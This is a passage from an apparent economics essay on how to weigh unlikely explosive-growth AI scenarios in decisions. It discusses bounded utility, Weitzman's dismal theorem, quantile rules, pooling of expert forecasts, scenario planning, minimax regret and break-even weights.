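In practice, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the decision. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually willing to take such risks, and that competition may push them further. A low γ might then describe their choice without justifying it.

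The standard function also uses one number for several attitudes. In Growiec and Prettner's model, γ sets both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. But someone could be very cautious about extinction and still be happy to wait for a much richer future. The two attitudes need separate parameters, which Growiec and Prettner leave for later work.

### A ceiling without a floor

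With γ above 1, the standard utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With γ below 1, the function has a lower bound but no upper bound, and log utility is unbounded in both directions.

Bounding utility from above keeps a small chance of extreme wealth from controlling the result, but an even smaller chance of extreme poverty can still control it. At γ = 2, the expected gain in the running example is 0.46. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that consumption falls to a thousandth of today's level. Utility there is 1 − 1,000, or −999, so including this outcome subtracts about 1.0 and makes the total negative.

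Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that such a tail can arise from ordinary statistical uncertainty and called the result the *dismal theorem*. It concerns how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Apart from a discount for time, the answer is the average value of an extra future unit,

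E[c^(−γ)] = E[e^(−γY)],

where E means the expected value and Y is the logarithm of future consumption. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, this average is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and they can't rule out that it is much larger than it has looked so far.

Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. The probability density of a very bad Y now falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The exponential rise eventually outgrows the fall in density, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More data delay the point where this happens but can't prevent it.

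Suppose γ is 2 and there are enough data for the density to fall as |Y|^(−30). When Y is −10, the density multiplied by the value of an extra unit is about 5 × 10^(−22), which is negligible. When Y is −100, it is about 7 × 10^26. But a Y of −100 means consuming far less than one atom of food a year, so, as with the hyperbola, the infinity comes from a part of the curve that can't describe anyone's life.

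Weitzman therefore added a floor on consumption, below which people die. He set the floor using the value of a life, measured in years of consumption. With γ = 2 and a value of 100 years, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. With a value of 1,000 years, which might be more suitable for a whole civilisation, it is about 0.1 percent.

The average is now finite, but it depends heavily on the floor. An extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much at the first floor as today, and a million times as much at the second. A one-in-10,000 chance of reaching the floor therefore adds about 1 to the average in the first case and 100 in the second. Weitzman warned that removing the infinity this way leaves an answer that depends on a number nobody knows well. Choosing a cap for an explosive curve has the same problem.

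### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argued that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. Utility has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of such low consumption has to shrink slowly enough, so a heavy tail alone isn't sufficient. If the density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, the average value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only when γ is at least k + 1.

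Nordhaus also objected to what the utility function implies. With γ above 1, it implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce everyone's consumption to zero, even if the probability of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as people put a finite value on reducing their own risk of death.

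Nordhaus tested whether the tail is heavy enough by examining output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Disasters in which output per person fell by at least 15 percent occurred in about 11 percent of ten-year periods. Across these disasters, the probability of output falling below a fraction c of its earlier level was roughly proportional to c^4.2. The exponent was only about 2.3 for the most extreme disasters, with a wide margin of error.

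Nordhaus concluded that with an exponent of 3, the average becomes infinite only if γ is at least 4, which is higher than most estimates of γ. The average actually becomes infinite once γ reaches the exponent itself, because the exponents describe cumulative probabilities, not densities. It is still finite at γ = 2, but not at γ = 3 if we use the exponent for the worst disasters.

National disasters are also weak evidence about a global collapse. A country in crisis can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, which wouldn't be possible if every country collapsed together. Nordhaus's data make the infinite result less plausible for the kinds of disaster we have seen, but they aren't enough to determine how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

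His most useful point for a decision-maker is that the theorem doesn't include the effects of policy. We can't use an infinite expected loss to decide how much to spend unless spending changes the probability or size of the loss. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they are equally bad under every option and don't affect the comparison.

Jones avoids the infinity by giving extinction a utility of zero, which makes the loss from extinction finite. But the function is still unreliable at low consumption. At γ = 2, it gives negative utility to anyone consuming less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that the lives of a large part of the world's population are worse than death. An analyst who uses the function for outcomes that include severe poverty needs a different formula for low consumption, with a floor and a reason for choosing it.

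### When explosive growth makes people poorer

Bounded utility reduces the importance of explosive growth only for people who share in it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers households that lose income to AI while total output rises. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises output by 50 percent but halves a household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25 percent. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before.

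Shares in AI companies would pay off in this scenario, when the household most needs the money, so they act as partial insurance. If the advance has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and brings no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. Nearly all of this premium comes from the household's loss. If the household kept its full share of output, the same formulas would make AI shares only about 4 percent more expensive than other shares, relative to dividends.

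Chen also considers a more extreme advance, in which output rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of its earlier level. The household's consumption halves, which makes an extra dollar 16 times as valuable to it. At a yearly probability of 0.5 percent, the expected value of the insurance is so high that the shares have no finite price. Risk aversion therefore produces an infinite value even with a ceiling on utility, which was meant to prevent one.

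AI agents wrote everything in the paper except the preface and most of one appendix. Chen notes in the preface that a proposition about when households would block AI development is wrong as written unless the model leaves out extinction. The share prices don't depend on that proposition.

The same reversal appears in the running example if we change only who gets the output. Suppose a household's consumption grows in line with output under ordinary growth but falls to half of today's level under explosive growth. The table shows how much the explosive model then contributes to the expected value of an extra unit of consumption in year 30.

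| γ | Value of an extra unit under ordinary growth | Value under explosive growth | Explosive model's share of the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 16 | 84% |

A higher γ now makes the 3 percent scenario more important. If everyone shared equally in the growth, an extra unit would be worth almost nothing in that scenario, and the scenario's share would be close to zero at every γ in the table.

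Redistribution could change the result again. In Chen's extreme case, a 30 percent tax on the owners of AI would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. An estimate of the value of explosive growth therefore needs an explicit assumption about who receives the gains, since applying a utility function to average output implicitly assumes that everyone does.

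## Deciding by the median or another quantile

A quantile can summarise a forecast, as in "median output in 30 years is 1.81 times today's". It can also be a decision rule, where someone picks the option with the best median, or the best 10th or 90th percentile. Using a quantile to decide needs much more justification than using it to summarise.

The table shows year 30 of the running example at different weights on explosive growth.

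| Weight on explosive growth | Mean output | Median | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 1% | 28.0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 3% | 80.4 | 1.81 | 2,620 |
| 10% | 264 | 1.81 | 2,620 |
| 49% | 1,285 | 1.81 | 2,620 |
| 51% | 1,337 | 2,620 | 2,620 |

The median stays the same as the weight rises from 0 to 49 percent, then jumps to 2,620 once the weight passes 50 percent. The 98th percentile makes the same jump at 2 percent.

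The median stays fixed only because the ordinary model predicts a single number. If ordinary growth instead follows a normal distribution around 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the median rises from 1.81 to about 3.3 as the weight on explosive growth goes from 0 to 49 percent, which is still a small response to a large change in the forecast.

The right quantile to report depends on how bad it is to guess too low compared with too high. Manski notes in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986 working paper, journal article 1988) that each quantile is the best single prediction for a particular weighting of these two errors. The median is best if guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high by the same amount, and the 98th percentile is best if guessing too low is 49 times as bad. In the running example, 1.81 is the best single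 prediction unless guessing too low is more than about 32 times as bad as guessing too high.

### Quantile maximization

Manski also proposed using quantiles to choose. The decision-maker fixes a number τ between 0 and 1, works out the probability distribution of outcomes for each option, and picks the option with the highest τ-quantile:

Q_τ = the smallest z for which the probability of an outcome of z or worse is at least τ.

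With τ = 0.5, this means choosing the option with the best median. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010) extended the rule to τ = 0, where people choose the option with the best worst case, and τ = 1, where they choose the one with the best best case. A lower τ means more caution about bad outcomes. Nothing in the theory favours the median, and Manski saw no compelling reason to treat it as the neutral choice.

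The rule requires probabilities and a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, but not a utility scale. If m is any function that preserves the ranking, then

Q_τ(m(u)) = m(Q_τ(u)),

so stretching or squeezing the scale never changes which option comes first. The previous section's arguments about γ, the value of a year of life and the ceiling on utility therefore become irrelevant. Someone choosing by the median has to agree that extinction is worse than poverty, but never has to decide how much worse. The rule also still works when a low-weight model reaches infinity.

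Rostek identified the conditions that people's choices must meet to follow this rule. The central condition is that every option has a pivotal event, which works like a typical scenario. Outcomes in all other events can change without affecting the choice, as long as those better than the pivotal outcome stay better and those worse stay worse. Rostek also cites a result by Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use only the ranking of outcomes and never prefer an option that is worse across the board, so anyone who wants to avoid a utility scale has few alternatives.

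### What the rule leaves out

The pivotal-event condition is hard to accept when the largest gains or losses are unlikely. Suppose output in 30 years will be 1.81, except for a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe that reduces it to zero. A safety programme would remove that risk at a cost of 1 percent of output. This would raise the mean from 1.76 to 1.79 but lower the median from 1.81 to 1.79, so a median-maximizer would reject the programme, as they would at any positive cost.

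If the programme were free, the median-maximizer would be indifferent to it. Manski thought the rule treated too many options as tied, and suggested breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third. But this helps only when the options are exactly equal on the earlier quantiles, so a cost of one dollar would be enough for the median-maximizer to reject the programme again.

A different τ could fix this case, but it would create a threshold at another weight. For example, suppose a project costs 1 percent of output under ordinary growth and adds 10 percent under explosive growth. Someone choosing by the 98th percentile rejects it if the weight on explosive growth is 1.9 percent and accepts it at 2.1 percent. By the mean, the project is worthwhile at any weight above about 0.007 percent, and by the median only above 50 percent. Under a quantile rule, most disagreements about the weight don't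 affect the decision, but one that crosses the threshold reverses it.

### Small risks that add up

Choices that each have the best median outcome can be terrible in combination. Suppose a gamble always yields 1 unit but also carries a 3 percent chance of a 100-unit loss. The median result is a gain of 1, so someone who maximizes the median accepts it. The next table shows the results when one person accepts many independent gambles of this kind.

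| Gambles accepted | Chance of at least one loss | Median total | Mean total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | +1 | −2 |
| 22 | 48.8% | +22 | −44 |
| 23 | 50.4% | −77 | −46 |
| 50 | 78.2% | −50 | −100 |
| 100 | 95.2% | −200 | −200 |

A median-maximizer who considers the gambles one at a time accepts all 100, but would refuse them as a package. The reverse happens with research projects that each cost 1 unit and have a 3 percent chance of returning 100. The median-maximizer rejects each one on its own, although a portfolio of 23 has a median profit of 77.

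The mean avoids this problem because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Quantiles don't generally add this way, and Manski warned that they can't simply be combined across stages of a gamble. A median-maximizer could judge whole policies instead of single choices, but would then have to decide how many choices make up a policy. In the table, the median-maximizer's decision changes between 22 and 23 choices.

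Suppose instead that all 100 gambles lose together, because each one loses only if the explosive-growth model is right. The package then has a 3 percent chance of losing 9,900, but its median is a gain of 100, so judging the whole package by its median doesn't help. This case is closer to the running example than independent gambles are.

### Averaging the tail

Banks have a similar problem with *Value-at-Risk*, a quantile of the distribution of losses. At the 95 percent level, one of the gambles above has a Value-at-Risk of −1, meaning a gain of 1, because it loses only 3 percent of the time. Two of them together have a 5.9 percent chance of at least one loss, which is above the 5 percent cutoff, so their combined Value-at-Risk is 98. Critics object that this measure can make spreading risks look dangerous. Rostek accepts that quantile maximization does not reward diversification, and advises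 against using it where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

*Expected shortfall* replaces the quantile with the average of everything beyond it, such as the average result in the worst 5 percent of cases. For one gamble, the worst 5 percent combines a 3 percent chance of losing 99 with a 2 percent chance of gaining 1, so the average is a loss of 59. For two gambles together, the average is a loss of about 100, less than twice 59, so spreading the risk improves the result by this measure. The safety programme also does better by this measure, because it raises the worst-5-percent average from 0.72 to 1.79.

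Used alone, however, expected shortfall leaves out the benefits of explosive growth, whereas the mean can obscure bad outcomes. In the original running example, the worst 5 percent of cases all lie on the ordinary curve, so their average stays at 1.81 whether explosive growth has a weight of 3 percent or 90 percent.

Averaging the top 5 percent instead gives 1,573, and this number changes smoothly with the weight. But like the mean, it depends heavily on the cap, and falls to 61 if output is capped at 100 times today's level.

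Any tail average also needs a numerical scale, so the choice of γ matters again. Expected shortfall can be infinite if the utility function has no floor, for the same reason as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. It is more practical to use expected shortfall as a constraint, choosing the option with the highest expected utility among those whose average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes is tolerable. Risk managers often use Value-at-Risk this way, as a limit while otherwise maximizing the mean.

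### Bates's 1.6 percent

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, argues for looking at the whole distribution of risk instead of its mean. Bates, a health economist by background, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had estimated a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if advanced AI is built.

Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which an AI catastrophe requires several things to happen in turn. For example, safe systems must be harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and a misbehaving system must gain enough power to overcome humanity. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent.

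Bates then drew one answer at random for each step, usually from different people, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the 5,000 simulated worlds, and 50 percent or more in around 5 percent of them. Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product low, while even the highest possible answer, 100 percent, can't raise it.

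The headline figure of 1.6 percent is a geometric mean, which gives low values much more influence than a simple average does. Bates wrote that "means are misleading" here and preferred to say that we probably live in a low-risk world.

That may be a fair description of the simulation, but it isn't the probability to use in a single decision. Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the foundation behind the prize but replied in a personal capacity, made the point with two coins. Flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, flip a second coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time, and if it lands tails, flip one that lands heads 1 percent of the time. The chance that the second flip is heads is simply

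0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50 percent.

When a decision concerns a single event and there is no chance to learn more first, only the mean of an uncertain probability affects the expected loss. The simple mean of Bates's 5,000 results is about 9.7 percent. Someone deciding how much to pay to remove this risk from an asset worth $100 billion should start from an expected loss of $9.7 billion, not $1.6 billion, even though the risk is below the mean in most of the simulated worlds.

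The spread does matter for repeated risks. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is either 1 percent or 19 percent, and the two are equally likely. The risk in the first year is then 10 percent. But the chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years is 51 percent, compared with 35 percent if the risk were known to be 10 percent every year, because each safe year makes the lower risk more likely. The spread also matters if research could show which risk is correct before anyone has to act. Bates recommended spending much more on such research.

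Another weakness is that the method treats the six answers as independent. If one person gives 20 percent for every step and another gives 95 percent, multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006 percent and 74 percent, which average 37 percent. Drawing each step's answer at random from either person cuts the average to 3.6 percent, although neither has changed their mind. Bates acknowledged that the method is very fragile when answers are correlated. Multiplying each respondent's own answers raised the simple mean from about 9.7 to 17 percent, so the mixing was a large part of why the original figure was low.

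### Pooling the experts

There is a similar dispute about how to combine experts' probabilities into one number. The usual candidates are the simple mean, the median and the *geometric mean of odds*. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of all n experts' odds, converted back to a probability. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts give 10 percent and 1 percent. The simple mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2 percent.

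The gap grows when someone gives an extreme answer. The next table shows estimates of the probability of explosive growth from two invented panels of five people.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four say 1%, one says 50% | 10.8% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Three say 1%, one says one in a billion, one says 50% | 10.6% | 1% | 0.1% |

One very confident sceptic barely changes the simple mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 25. A single answer of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other four panellists answered. The simple mean is biased towards high answers, because on a panel of five it can never fall below a fifth of the highest one. If we use the second panel's pooled probability as the weight in the running example, mean output in year 30 is 279 when we pool with the simple mean, 28 with the median and 4.4 with the geometric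 mean of odds.

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point out that it has scored better than the mean and the median on large sets of past forecasts. It also gives the same answer whether new shared evidence is applied before or after pooling. But the scores are weak evidence about how to pool forecasts of one-in-a-thousand events, which happen too rarely to test the methods well.

The choice should depend on why the experts disagree. If each probability comes from a different model, and exactly one model is right, the simple mean is correct for the same reason as in the coin example. The running example combines its two growth models this way. If the experts have all considered the same arguments and each gives an overall judgment, the geometric mean of odds is easier to defend, as long as the organisers check any answer close to zero before including it.

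When panel members care about the published result, the median gives them less reason to exaggerate than the average does. Rostek considers a planner who asks citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and builds the average of their answers. With 100 citizens whose wishes are spread evenly over the scale, everyone who wants less than 0.495 should answer 0 and everyone who wants more than 0.505 should answer 1. If the planner builds the median instead, nobody gains by exaggerating. A forecaster who hopes to influence policy has the same incentive to exaggerate when answers are averaged, which is a good reason to publish the panel's median. Anyone who needs a model weight should still ask for the individual answers, because the median doesn't show whether the highest one was 2 percent or 50 percent.

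## Planning with separate scenarios

A planner can use scenario analysis instead of combining the growth models. The planner chooses several possible futures, estimates each option's result in each one, and looks for an option that does acceptably in all of them. The planner also decides in advance which early signs would change the plan.

### Three scenarios for the US economy in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that calculates how output, wages and unemployment would change over time under given assumptions about AI. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

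The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. Three assumptions describe AI's direct effect: the share of tasks it can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity when they do. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of tasks by 2030 and people use it for those tasks 60 percent of the time, so AI does or assists with 30 percent of all work. Productivity on that work is 2.2 times higher, a gain of 0.80 in natural logarithms.

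The economy-wide rise in productivity is roughly

labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × log gain = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80,

or 14 percent. The full model gives 13.4 percent. Higher productivity also attracts investment, so the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and output 32 percent higher.

The effect on workers depends on how much of the work AI takes over completely, which is half in the modest scenario and 90 percent in the extreme one. This automation reduces demand for people in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent of US workers. Each year, their wages close half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed, and firms lay people off while wages adjust. Unemployment rises because laid-off workers can't quickly change occupations, for example from software engineer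 to electrician.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
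| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Averaging these columns would hide who gains and who loses. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP.

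Each scenario also contains a lot of uncertainty. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, cognitive workers' wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI and 2.6 percent of these workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, their wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI and 24 percent of them would be unemployed. A government planning support for these workers would need very different programmes in the two cases.

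Even the extreme scenario is much milder than the explosive model in the running example. Growth reaches about half the usual 30 percent threshold, and the model stops at 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also can't produce a singularity, because research doesn't feed back into how much AI can automate. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the model, reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

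### Scenarios without probabilities

Korinek and colleagues write that they "attach no probabilities" to the scenarios, although they think none of the three can be ruled out today. Readers therefore can't calculate an expected value from the paper alone, and they shouldn't assume that the substantial scenario is the most likely because it is in the middle.

Readers may supply weights without noticing. A simple average of the three output gains gives each scenario a weight of one third, which few economists would defend for the extreme scenario. That average is 14 percent, and the extreme scenario provides 77 percent of it. With a weight of 3 percent on the extreme scenario and the rest split equally between the other two, the average is 5.8 percent and the extreme scenario provides 17 percent of it. That share is much smaller than in the running example, mainly because the forecast covers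 only a few years.

The paper's survey of 10,980 US adults doesn't provide the missing weights. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked respondents what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, how much work it would do alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. For the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, they ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was output 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of these respondents, the implied output gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

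Anthropic reports that around 10 percent of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, which is a share of people rather than a probability. A respondent who gives the extreme scenario a one-in-five chance would probably give answers closer to a milder scenario, and so would not count towards the 10 percent.

The economists in the earlier survey gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent probability. That probability wouldn't work as a weight for the extreme scenario either, because the economists expected far slower growth under rapid progress than the scenario produces.

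### Robust decision making

Researchers at the think tank RAND developed *robust decision making* as a method for planning under *deep uncertainty*. Uncertainty is deep when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or which model connects actions to results. The dispute over explosive growth fits this description well.

The method starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, find the conditions in which the plan fails, and look for changes that would help. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis "backward", by asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another.

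In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most for whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would later choose to cover. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both assumed that Congress would cover none and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but under almost any other assumption it would save them money.

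RAND also tested a water agency's 25-year plan in 200 cases. Costs were too high in nearly 120 of them, but only when lower rainfall, less water reaching the aquifer and a larger climate effect on imported water occurred together. A revised plan kept the same early investments but added a review every five years to correct any large shortfall. Under that plan, costs were too high in about 30 cases. Lempert and colleagues report that even people who doubted climate change supported it. People who disagree about how much weight to give explosive growth might likewise agree on a plan that works at any plausible weight.

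### Minimax regret

Suppose a government is deciding how to help people who lose their jobs to AI. It can wait, start a small programme that it can expand later, or build a large programme now. The table gives invented total costs in billions of dollars, including the harm to workers who don't get help in time.

| Option | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 900 |
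| Small programme | 10 | 20 | 300 | 200 |
| Large programme | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the government can afford to lose up to $300 billion in any scenario, both programmes are acceptable and waiting is not. The small programme is then the natural choice because it costs much less in the two milder scenarios. But if the limit is $250 billion, only the large programme is acceptable. The limit therefore needs as much justification as a model weight would.

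*Minimax regret* avoids setting a limit. An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its result and the best result available in that scenario. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over options c: the maximum over scenarios s of [best result in s − result of c in s].

The small programme's largest regret is 200, in the extreme scenario, where it costs 300 and the large programme costs 100. The large programme's largest regret is 100, in the modest scenario, so it is the better choice under minimax regret.

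The minimax regret formula does not use probabilities. With weights of 70, 27 and 3 percent on the three scenarios, the expected costs are about $41 billion for waiting, $21 billion for the small programme and $100 billion for the large one. Minimax regret still selects the large programme, and would even if the extreme scenario had a weight of one in a billion.

An explosive scenario can therefore determine the minimax-regret choice even when its weight is too small to affect the mean. The earlier project costs 1 percent of output under ordinary growth and adds 10 percent under explosive growth. In year 30, the regret from accepting it is 0.018 if growth is ordinary, and the regret from rejecting it is 262 if growth is explosive. The project raises the mean only if explosive growth has a weight above 0.007 percent. Minimizing the maximum regret means accepting it whatever the weight, as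 long as explosive growth is on the list of scenarios.

Measuring results in utility can reverse this. With γ = 2, the project brings only a tiny benefit to people who are already 2,620 times richer, so accepting the project carries the larger regret. Minimax regret then rejects the project even if explosive growth is 99.9 percent likely, although expected utility favours it whenever that probability is above 99.4 percent.

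Adding an option that nobody should choose can also change which programme is best under the rule. Suppose the government could cut existing support for workers, which would save $120 billion in the modest scenario but cost $100 billion in the substantial one and $2 trillion in the extreme one. The large programme now costs $220 billion more than the best option in the modest scenario, so its largest regret rises to $220 billion. The small programme is now the best choice under the rule because its largest regret is still $200 billion.

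Climate economists have applied minimax regret to rival models. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, combined six climate models with seven discount rates to make 42 cases. They compared 43 policies, 42 of which were each the best for one case. Minimax regret led them to a relatively low discount rate. Weitzman reached a similar conclusion for the distant future by averaging discount factors, which, unlike minimax regret, requires probabilities.

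### Choosing which scenarios to include

The main objection to scenario planning is that leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If the scenario is included, minimax regret counts its regret in full. A planner who refuses to choose between weights of 1 and 3 percent therefore still makes a much larger choice by deciding whether to include the scenario.

Published lists of scenarios differ a great deal. The three Anthropic scenarios leave out catastrophic risks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes five paths for world output per person to 2050 from other studies, including an intelligence explosion and human extinction. Adding extinction to a minimax-regret table could justify almost any spending on an option that prevents it.

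Using thousands of model runs instead of a few scenarios makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary, but counting the runs in which a plan succeeds implicitly weights the scenarios again. Suppose an analyst runs a model at growth rates spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent a year. A quarter of the runs then have growth of at least 30 percent. If the analyst prefers the plan that succeeds in the most runs, they have in effect given explosive growth a weight of 25 percent.

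In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a general version of this problem. A measure of how widely a plan succeeds seems to act as a probability measure, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They think the objection may be answerable. It is much weaker when analysts use the runs only to find out under what conditions a plan fails, as RAND did with terrorism insurance, rather than how often.

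Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each scenario a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 and multiplying its regrets by that number. They offer this as a compromise because they consider it too rigid to treat every scenario as either possible or impossible, as standard decision theory does. In the jobs example, if the milder scenarios have full membership and the extreme scenario has a membership of 0.1, the largest weighted regrets are 90 for waiting, 20 for the small programme and 100 for the large one. The small programme is the best choice by this measure, and would be at any membership below 0.5 for the extreme scenario.

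Degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1, and Dominitz and Manski say they aren't probabilities. But someone still has to choose the numbers, and it's hard to say what evidence would justify 0.4 over 0.6. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether decision-makers find the idea useful.

### Calculating a break-even weight

A *break-even weight* is the model weight at which a decision changes. It shows how much probability a planner must give a scenario to justify a choice, so others can see and dispute that judgment.

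Suppose an option costs C more than the alternative if the scenario doesn't happen, and saves G if it does. With weight w on the scenario, the option has the better expected result when w × G is greater than (1 − w) × C. The break-even weight is therefore

w* = C / (C + G).

Dominitz and Manski give an equivalent formula for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively, where w is the probability that the patient is ill.

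In the jobs example, the small programme costs 10 more than waiting in the modest scenario and saves 700 in the extreme one. If the substantial scenario has no weight, the break-even weight on the extreme scenario is 10/710, or 1.4 percent. Any weight on the substantial scenario lowers this figure, because the small programme is also better than waiting in that scenario.

The large programme costs 90 more than the small one in the modest scenario and 80 more in the substantial one, but saves 200 in the extreme one. It breaks even when the extreme scenario has a weight of between 29 and 31 percent, depending on how the remaining weight is divided between the other two.

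The small programme therefore has the lowest expected cost whenever the extreme scenario has a weight between 1.4 and about 29 percent. A forecaster who gives that scenario 3 percent and one who gives it 20 percent would disagree greatly about mean output, but both should choose the small programme. A minister who wants the large programme has to argue either that the extreme scenario has a weight of roughly 30 percent or more, or that expected cost is the wrong basis for the decision.

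A break-even weight is only as reliable as the estimates of C and G. If the large programme saved $1 trillion in the extreme scenario instead of $200 billion, its break-even weight would fall to about 8 percent. In a long-run growth forecast, G may depend on where explosive growth stops, so a planner should calculate the break-even weight for several caps. If G is infinite, the break-even weight is zero and the calculation no longer helps.

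When two estimates are uncertain, a map can show which option is better for each combination of values, as RAND's did for terrorism insurance. With either method, someone still has to judge which side of the line we are on, but that is usually easier than choosing an exact weight. Further research on the weight is most useful when plausible estimates fall on both sides of the line.

### Early signs that would change the plan

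The small programme is attractive partly because the government can expand it, but expansion helps only if evidence of the extreme scenario arrives in time. Korinek and colleagues find that their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek as expecting the next year or two to show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. The article also reports the economists' warning that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

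The share of work done with AI should give an earlier signal than unemployment. The model starts this share at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. Under its assumed adoption curves, the share reaches about 2.2 percent by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one.

These levels are hard to measure. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues assumed that people used it for only 10 percent of the work it could affect, because firms that adopt AI use it for only some of their tasks. They estimated which tasks AI can affect from the use of just one AI system, Anthropic's Claude. If the starting estimate were wrong by a factor of two, a planner looking only at the level in 2028 could easily mistake one scenario for another.

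The change since 2026 is more informative, as long as the method of measurement stays the same. By the start of 2028, the share would be 1.6 times its starting level in the modest scenario, 2.8 times in the substantial one and 5.3 times in the extreme one. The government could commit now to expanding its programme if the share has quadrupled by then. It would also need to check more often than the water agency, which does reviews every five years, because unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches 11.9 percent two years later.

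## The fanaticism objection and the cost of avoiding it

A break-even weight is useful only when the stakes are limited. If the possible gain has no upper limit, someone who maximizes expected value will give up any certain benefit for a chance, however small, at a large enough prize. Many people reject expected value because they find this absurd, but philosophers have found that the alternatives have strange consequences too.

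### What fanaticism is

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, gives an exact definition. Take any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v. *Fanaticism* is the view that there is always some finite value V so large that

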